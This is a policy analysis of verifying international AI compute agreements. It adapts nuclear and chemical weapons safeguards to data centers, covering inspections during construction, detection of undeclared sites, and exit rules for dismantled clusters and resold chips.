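IAEA staff study the answers and drawings before they visit. They decide where to measure material and put cameras, and they list the equipment the plant cannot run without. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*, a 2014 guide for designers and operators, a state can mark each piece of information as conceptual, preliminary or fixed, so inspectors know which parts of the design may still change.

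On an early visit to a reactor site, inspectors may examine and photograph the concrete molds before workers fill them. On later visits, they walk through the building with detailed plans, checking that it matches them and looking for anything the plans leave out. They also check the plant's maximum capacity, including how far someone could misuse it. During commissioning, they confirm that the records match the finished plant and that their own equipment works.

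The checks continue after the plant opens. The paper behind the 1992 rule, which Rosenthal and colleagues reprint, describes the authority to verify a design as "a continuing right which does not expire when a facility goes into operation". The right also continues after a plant closes, so inspectors can return to check that nobody has restarted it.

Inspectors make repeat visits to a nuclear plant partly because it rarely stays as its designers drew it. The IAEA guide warns that the original design, the as-built drawings and the way the plant currently operates can differ significantly. AI clusters change much faster than reactors. Colossus 1, for example, doubled its number of chips within six months. If an AI agreement let inspectors check a design only until the first job ran, their information would be out of date within months.

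Inspectors also need access to the whole site. Under the original nuclear agreements, routine inspections covered only agreed points inside declared plants. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors access to every building on the site, and states that accept it must describe what each one contains. On a campus like Abilene, where the halls were built one after another, an inspector who could enter only the first would learn little about the cluster's final size.

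### A questionnaire for AI clusters

No AI agreement has such a form yet. The invented one below adapts the nuclear questions to a data center.

| Item | What the state would declare | Best time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Capacity of the grid connection, on-site generators, transformers and supply to each hall | Once the equipment is in place, and again under a test load |
| Cooling | How much heat each system can remove, with backup units marked | Once the equipment is in place, and again under a test load |
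| Hall layout | Every room, with its size and purpose | Before workers close the walls, ceilings and floors |
| Rack positions | The number of positions, the power supply to each, and the planned type of chip | When workers fit out the hall, and again as racks arrive |
| Network | Switches, cables and ducts within and between halls, and links to other sites | Before workers cover the ducts, and during installation for the rest |
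| Space for growth | Empty rack positions, spare ducts, room for more chillers or transformers, and halls not yet built | At every visit |
| Monitoring equipment | Space, power, lighting and data lines for the inspectors' devices | On the drawings, before construction starts |

Only a few of these features are hidden once the building is finished. Builders bury cable ducts and pipes in trenches or under floors, and close off the spaces behind walls and above ceilings. Chillers, transformers, switches and racks stay visible, so missing an early visit matters less than it would at a nuclear plant, where concrete may cover pipes that carry nuclear material.

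The ducts between halls warrant a separate visit before they are buried. If states declare the largest possible arrangement, an empty duct may count as a link, because technicians can pull fiber through it without digging. An inspector who visits while the trench is open can photograph it to record whether it contains a duct.

**Converted buildings.** Inspectors may not have this opportunity where a company moves into an old factory or warehouse, as xAI did at Colossus 1 and in Southaven, because the floors and walls are already there. They would have to rely on the original drawings and compare the building's outside dimensions with those of the rooms inside. They could still watch the new power, cooling and network equipment being installed.

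### From electricity to chips

For a declaration, the most useful result of these checks is an upper limit on the number of chips a hall can run. Either power or cooling may set that limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts, or about one kilowatt each. If a hall has a 30-megawatt power supply but can remove only 25 megawatts of heat, it can run only about 25,000 H100s.

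Newer chips would get more computing out of the same power, so inspectors should record two figures for computing capacity, one based on the chips the operator plans to install and one based on the most efficient chips on the market. The IAEA similarly checks the most a plant could do. Builders also install spare chillers and transformers in case others fail, which complicates the count because an operator could use the spares to run more chips, at the risk of an outage.

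Inspectors can also find errors by comparing items on the form. Suppose a state declares a hall with 25 megawatts of power, but the drawings show 350 positions for racks that each draw more than 100 kilowatts. Those racks would need over 35 megawatts. The operator may plan to leave a third of the positions empty, or the declaration may omit a larger power supply. Months before the first rack arrives, inspectors can ask which explanation is correct.

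### Room for the inspectors' own equipment

The IAEA's equipment needs space, a reliable power supply and a way to send data. Designers can't choose the exact position of a camera until the layout is final, but they can provide lighting, electricity and openings for cables much earlier. The IAEA estimates that safeguards can cost as little as 0.1% of the capital cost of a nuclear power plant when designers do this. Adding the same equipment to a finished plant can cost significantly more and disrupt its operation.

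A data center might need far more monitoring devices than a reactor. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may need one sensor or network tap (a device that copies passing data) for every chip to verify chip use with small margins of error. Campus A, the invented site with 100,000 H100s, would then need 100,000 devices. One sensor per rack might be enough if inspectors accepted larger errors. Technicians could install these devices more easily while racks were arriving than in a running cluster.

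But the most powerful taps, which would capture all the traffic between chips, will need more than a well-planned building. Engineers would have to redesign the networking hardware next to the chips, or even inside the same package. The inspectorate would have to negotiate the redesign with manufacturers long before anyone chose a site.

### Hidden rooms and the weight of the evidence

Baker and colleagues describe a narrower purpose for DIV, in which inspectors would visit a known data center during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms where an undeclared cluster could run. An earlier paper by Baker, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), suggests that states could declare the function of every room. It combines DIV with inspectors who monitor the exits of rooms and buildings and look for undeclared chips.

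Drawings show which rooms exist but not what an operator puts in them later. Inspectors can still learn a lot about a room's possible uses from its equipment. A storeroom for spare chips, for example, needs shelves and a lock. If it also has five megawatts of power and cooling, it could run thousands of chips, and the state should have to explain why the room has that capacity.

Baker and colleagues list DIV among 15 methods that they call "merely supplemental", along with satellite images, security cameras and inspections for undeclared clusters. A method is supplemental if it cannot achieve any of their verification goals by itself, or if a determined state could clearly get around it. They base verification on six other approaches: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They add that evading even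 a weak check can expose a state to stronger ones, because evasion takes more contractors and staff, any of whom might talk.

This ranking seems right for the question Baker and colleagues ask, which is whether a state uses its chips within the rules. DIV is more useful for checking a declaration, because visits to a site can directly establish how many halls it has, how much power they can use and which of them the operator could connect. Visits also need no new technology, whereas the methods based on chips, taps and sensors still need substantial research. But the low ranking is fair for finding undeclared sites, since DIV begins only once a state has declared something.

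### Would anyone notice an undeclared building site?

The chances depend mainly on size. The table compares two published judgments, with cluster size in H100-equivalents. The second assumes that nobody is trying to hide the cluster.

| Size of cluster | Scher and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | Detectable |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services could probably find it | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite |
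| 1,000 | Unsure | Much harder, because the cooling equipment looks ordinary |
| 100 | Quite difficult to find | Nothing distinctive on the outside |

Cooling explains most of the drop. A cluster of 10,000 fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with an array of them stands out. A cluster of 1,000 can use the type of chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a cluster of 100 needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

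The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes from one study, for which the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single study cannot establish how small a site anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

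All these estimates are for finished data centers, which are easier to identify than building sites. A new hall without its cooling and power equipment looks much like a warehouse. At Abilene, the fourth building was easy to identify even as a bare shell because it stood beside three others, but the same shell in an empty field could have been almost any kind of building. Outsiders may notice a large undeclared site within weeks but still need months to recognize it as a data center.

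**Satellite images and permits.** Epoch AI's timelines for Abilene and Colossus 2 are good evidence that inspectors could watch a known site from outside. Epoch AI found its candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, so the timelines are weaker evidence that inspectors could find a site in a country where companies announce nothing and local authorities keep permits secret.

**Power records** can help inspectors identify a data center because, unlike most offices and shops, it draws roughly the same power day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, some factories and some refrigerated buildings have a similar pattern, and the US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A building site uses little electricity until testing starts, so meter readings reveal a data center only late in construction. Applications for grid connections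 come earlier, but many never result in a connection. Foreign inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, and some sites generate their own power.

The number of buildings to check grows quickly as clusters get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. For sites large enough for 1,000 H100-equivalents, they can only put the number between about 1,325 and 30,000.

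The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, unless the treaty's council changes the limit. If a country had 300 suspicious buildings, inspectors would need 15 years to visit them all at that limit, so they would first have to narrow the list using supply records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. They estimate that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough effort to trace owners, so tracing puts only a loose limit on the size of a secret cluster. The treaty draft prohibits deliberate concealment from satellites and other national means of verification, so a state caught hiding a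 building site would have broken the agreement even if the building had no chips in it.

### Trade secrets and military sites

A competitor could learn from a network plan how many chips a company intends to link and how. Companies will resist handing the plan over, although it is probably less sensitive than what runs on the chips. Baker and colleagues similarly say that information about who owns computing hardware is of limited use to a rival, while models, data and code are the core of an AI company's business. They acknowledge that an adversary could use the locations of data centers to choose military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases to each other.

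The treaty draft includes some protection against spying by inspectors. The inspected state must approve the members of a challenge inspection team, and they may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. States could also keep their most sensitive drawings on site, as they can under the nuclear rules.

Some problems with inspections are easier to avoid when a company is choosing a site. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities, where an inspector might see secrets unrelated to AI, and separate from other computing. If the same building housed a large non-AI system, inspectors could learn little about the AI chips from the building's total power draw. A questionnaire should therefore cover a site's other users as well as its owner.

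### Enough inspectors, at the right time

Campus A shows how many visits DIV might take. Each of its four halls takes nine months to build, and a new one starts every three months. Suppose inspectors visit each hall three times: one month after work starts, to see the ducts before the floor covers them; after five months, to see the rooms before workers close the walls; and on opening day, to count the chips. That makes 12 visits between months 4 and 21, including one in every month from 10 to 15. It might be simpler to keep an inspector at the site for those six months.

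The number of inspectors needed looks manageable. If 50 such campuses were under construction at once, the inspectorate would make about 400 visits a year. If each visit took two inspectors a week, and each inspector could travel 25 weeks a year, it would need 32 inspectors. These figures are invented and leave out the people who study drawings and inspect working clusters.

Timing is the greater problem. At Campus A, inspectors have four months between visiting to see the ducts and visiting to see the rooms. If a builder went through the same stages in the 122 days that Colossus 1 took, the gap would be less than two months. A trench might be open for only a few days. A builder can't hold up a hall worth billions of dollars until an inspector gets a visa, and a two-week delay would add more than a tenth to a 122-day project.

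An agreement could require the state to announce the date of each important step, such as closing a floor. If no inspector came, the builder could continue but would have to photograph the work in full. The photographs would be weaker evidence than a visit, because the builder takes them, but inspectors could later choose a few places at random and ask the operator to open them up.

Reusing a design also saves inspectors time. According to the IAEA guide, analyzing a standard design should take little effort if inspectors already have a well-understood way of monitoring it. A company that builds the same hall ten times could submit one full set of drawings and then declare only the differences. Inspectors would study the first hall closely, then check the other nine mainly for departures from the design.

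## When does a dismantled cluster stop being declarable?

Under both the nuclear and chemical rules, a plant stays declarable after it stops operating, usually until inspectors confirm that nobody can easily restart it. This approach suits the building that a dismantled AI cluster leaves behind, but it works less well for the chips, which can be running at another site within weeks.

### Closed-down and decommissioned nuclear plants

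Article 18 of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), distinguishes closed-down plants from decommissioned ones. A plant is closed-down once its operator has stopped work and removed the nuclear material. It is decommissioned only when the operator has also removed or disabled the equipment essential for its use, so that nobody can handle or process nuclear material there.

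A research reactor without fuel is closed-down, but its owner could order more fuel and restart it. If workers have cut up the tank that held the core, the owner would have to build a new reactor.

| Status | State of the plant | Main duties that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Work has stopped, but nuclear material is still there | Accounting for the material, and inspections |
| Closed-down | The material has gone, but the equipment could still work | A description of every building on the site, updated by May 15 each year, and access for inspectors |
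| Decommissioned | Essential equipment is gone or disabled | Access for inspectors to confirm this |

A state's safeguards duties for a nuclear plant last until the IAEA has determined that the plant is decommissioned, according to *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Announcing that the plant has closed doesn't end them. Hundreds of plants around the world have shut down permanently or are on their way to doing so.

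Inspection work gets lighter during decommissioning. As material and equipment leave a nuclear plant, inspectors spend less time measuring material and more time checking for design changes and equipment that still works, according to *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities*.

Inspectors also have to be able to reach the equipment. Murray, Horton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Determination of ‘Decommissioned for Safeguards Purposes’ of the Post-Accident Facilities* that this is impossible in many parts of plants that have had accidents. The same problem would arise if a state reported that a fire had destroyed 10,000 chips in a hall too dangerous to enter.

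### Destroying or converting a chemical weapons plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter with former weapons plants because it bans them. Under Article V, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, a state must close such a plant within 90 days of joining and then destroy it. The other periods in the table come from the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, Part V of the convention's Verification Annex. States that joined late have adjusted deadlines.

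| Step | Period |
|---|---|
| Give the OPCW a detailed plan | At least 180 days before destruction or conversion starts |
| Agree on the plan with the Executive Council | At least 60 days before it starts |
| Finish destroying a plant | 10 years after the convention took effect for Schedule 1 plants, 5 years for others |
| Finish converting a plant to peaceful use | 6 years after the convention took effect |
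| Give inspectors access to a converted plant at any time | For 10 years after conversion |

To close a plant, the state disconnects the production equipment, blocks the pipes and cuts off road and rail access for heavy transport. Inspectors seal the equipment and may return up to four times a year. The owner may do safety maintenance but may not replace process equipment. An AI agreement could apply most of these measures to an empty hall. The operator would disconnect the transformers and inspectors would seal the loading dock, so that nobody could bring in racks unnoticed.

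Destroying a chemical weapons plant means destroying the buildings as well as the equipment. The OPCW ends its regular checks once inspectors have confirmed that every item on the plant's inventory is gone. Demolishing a data center would make sense only under an agreement that banned large clusters, and even then the owner would have a good case for using the building for something else.

The rules for conversion are therefore a better model. The owner must destroy all specialized equipment and remove the features that distinguish the building from an ordinary chemical plant. Under Article V, the converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other peaceful factory. It may not handle Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals.

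For ten years, the state also reports annually on what the converted plant does. Part V sets no notice period for later changes to the plant, although the agreement that the state and the OPCW negotiate for each plant could include one. After ten years, the Executive Council decides what further checks are needed, so verification does not end automatically.

The OPCW's guidance on declarations requires a joining state to declare every chemical weapons plant it has had since January 1, 1946, including any that it destroyed long ago. The state must also declare past transfers of production equipment, giving the recipient, the date and, if known, what happened to the equipment. If it has lost some of its records of transfers before 1970, it may declare the information it still has and explain the gaps.

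### Why clusters are different

The rules for ending safeguards on nuclear material are separate from those for the plant. Under the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA stops safeguarding material once it determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is unusable, or is practically irrecoverable. If a state exports the material, safeguards in that state end when the receiving state takes responsibility for it. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must give 180 days' notice before further processing certain waste that has left safeguards but contains plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because processing could recover them.

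AI chips resemble both the material and the essential equipment. They do the cluster's computing, but they can be trucked away. They also make up much of the cluster's value. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the 50,000 chips in two halls of Campus A would have cost around $1.6 billion new. Their owner is unlikely to scrap them while they still work, and they may work for six years or more.

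The emptied hall still has its power, cooling and cables, so refilling it might take less than the three months or so that installing 50,000 chips probably took at Abilene. The new chips would probably be faster too. With the same power supply, two of Campus A's halls could hold newer chips equivalent to about 86,000 H100s, up from 50,000. Including the two halls that kept their H100s, the campus would have the equivalent of 136,000, more than at its original peak.

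An emptied hall is therefore "closed-down" in the nuclear sense. The owner could make it "decommissioned" by removing the transformers and chillers that serve it. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, so satellites would have a good chance of spotting it being reinstalled. But the owner may refuse to remove it if the hall will house ordinary servers, which also need power and cooling. Inspectors could then treat the hall as a converted plant and keep a right to visit.

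### The treaty draft's rule for retired chips

Under Article V of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working until the inspectorate has arranged for someone to certify their destruction. States may not destroy chips without oversight, and nobody may salvage or resell chip components without permission.

Without the rule, an operator could report 5,000 working chips as broken, stop accounting for them and install them elsewhere. It could also claim to have shredded chips that it had hidden. The ban on salvage has much the same purpose as the notice for nuclear waste, because a board that no longer works may still carry usable memory or processors.

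Taken literally, though, the rule covers very small businesses. Broken chips count in full towards the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, so a repair shop with 17 broken H100s on its shelves would have to be declared.

The draft has no comparable rule for buildings, so a hall drops out of the next register once its chips are removed, even if it could house new ones a week later. As with new halls, this gap matters most if a state has a hidden stock of chips.

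### Three exit rules at Campus A

Suppose the operator of Campus A empties two of the four halls at month 60 and sells the chips. Campus A now has 50,000 H100-equivalents of installed capacity, and the invented agreement requires states to declare sites with more than 60,000.

| Buyer | Chips bought | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company in the same country | 20,000 | They join 45,000 others at one site, which becomes declarable |
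| Company abroad | 15,000 | They go to a site that stays below the threshold |
| Dealer | 10,000 | The dealer resells them in lots of ten to 1,000 customers |
| Recycler | 5,000 | The recycler scraps them |

The simplest rule removes a cluster from the register once it is **below the threshold on one date**, so Campus A leaves at month 60. The owner of a site that has really shrunk can stop declaring it immediately. But of the 100,000 chips that inspectors could count at the campus before the sale, only the 20,000 at the cloud company's site would still be at a declared site. The 50,000 that stay at Campus A could still train a leading model.

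The rule is also easy to abuse. Instead of selling the chips, the operator could truck 40,000 of them to a warehouse the day before the count and bring them back the day after. Even if the agreement forbade this, as the treaty draft does, inspectors who had just lost access to the campus would struggle to prove it had happened.

A cluster could stop being declarable once it has stayed **below the threshold for a set period**. If the period is three years, like the look-back for Schedule 2 chemical plants, Campus A stays on the register until month 96. Inspectors can keep visiting the remaining chips, and they would notice if the operator refilled the empty halls. The owner of a shrunken site would have to accept three more years of inspections, though the inspectorate could make them less frequent.

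A lower threshold for leaving the register than for joining it would add some protection. If a site had to fall below 30,000 chips to leave, Campus A would stay on the register with its 50,000 chips however long it waited. Neither version helps inspectors track the chips the operator sold.

**If every chip must be accounted for**, Campus A stays on the register until the inspectorate has matched each of the 50,000 serial numbers to a known site, a receiving state that accepts responsibility or a destruction certificate. The cloud company's chips are easy to match, and so are the recycler's if an inspector watches the shredding. Matching the dealer's chips could take years, and a single customer who had moved away or gone bankrupt could keep the campus on the register forever.

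The seller has no control over such customers, so its responsibility should end when the next owner accepts the chips in writing. The rule would also need some tolerance for losses. A 1% tolerance would let Campus A stop being declarable with 500 of the sold chips missing. Those 500 chips would take about 58 days to complete a run of 10^24 operations, the size at which the treaty draft's ban begins.

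But small tolerances add up. If every owner in the world were allowed to lose 1% of its chips, about 200,000 H100-equivalents could go missing, enough to fill Campus A twice. The inspectorate would have to keep a running total of losses for each state instead of excusing them site by site.

Accounting for the chips also doesn't stop the operator from reusing the building. If the inspectorate traced all 50,000 chips within six months, the campus could come off the register at month 66 and the operator could start refilling its halls the next day.

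| Exit rule | Campus A leaves the register | Would inspectors see the halls refill? | Would they know where the sold chips went? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold on one date | Month 60 | No | Only those that reach a declared site |
| Below the threshold for three years | Month 96 | Yes, until then | Only those that reach a declared site |
| Every chip accounted for | When the last chip is traced, or never | Only while tracing continues | Yes, nearly all |

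An agreement probably needs both the waiting period, which covers the building, and the accounting, which covers the chips. One can finish before the other. Campus A could leave the register after three inactive years even if the inspectorate was still looking for some of the dealer's chips, as long as those chips stayed on a separate list.

### The second-hand market

Tracking used chips would burden the people who trade in them. The treaty draft's transfer rule sets no minimum size, so the dealer's 1,000 sales would require 1,000 approvals. A university buying ten used H100s would have to wait for approval, and its purchase would go into an international file.

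Scher and colleagues treat small sales less strictly in their notes than in their main text. They expect states to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and they decided against formal registration of every sale partly because they do not expect many loose chips to be unaccounted for. A few sales like Campus A's could leave many chips unaccounted for. If one buyer used front companies to buy all 1,000 of the dealer's lots, it would have a cluster of 10,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^25 operations in 29 days.

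Losing track of chips is also hard to undo. Scher and colleagues think it might take two to five years to develop security features that let inspectors monitor chips anywhere, without gathering them in declared buildings. They are optimistic that technicians could then add these features to existing chips in one or two years, but only if someone is already tracking the chips.

Keeping records is cheap by comparison. If registering each chip's sale cost $100, registering Campus A's 50,000 chips would cost $5 million, which is 0.3% of their price when new, or 3% if they sold for a tenth of that price. The delays and approvals are the larger burden. Most of them could be avoided if sellers recorded the buyer and serial number for every chip and the inspectorate only had to approve sales that took a buyer's total above 16 H100-equivalents.

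Small buyers could also own chips that are kept in someone else's data center. Scher and colleagues suggest that when small clusters have to move into a larger data center, their owners keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The university, for example, could buy its ten H100s and leave them in a declared hall.

Broken chips call for a different concession, because the treaty draft requires a certificate for each one even though few people want to buy them. If 2% of Campus A's 100,000 chips failed every year, the operator would have about 2,000 to dispose of. It could lock them in a sealed container and have an inspector watch them being shredded once a year. Repairers could apply for a standing permit to reuse parts that do no computing, such as fans and power supplies, but memory and processors would stay under the ban.
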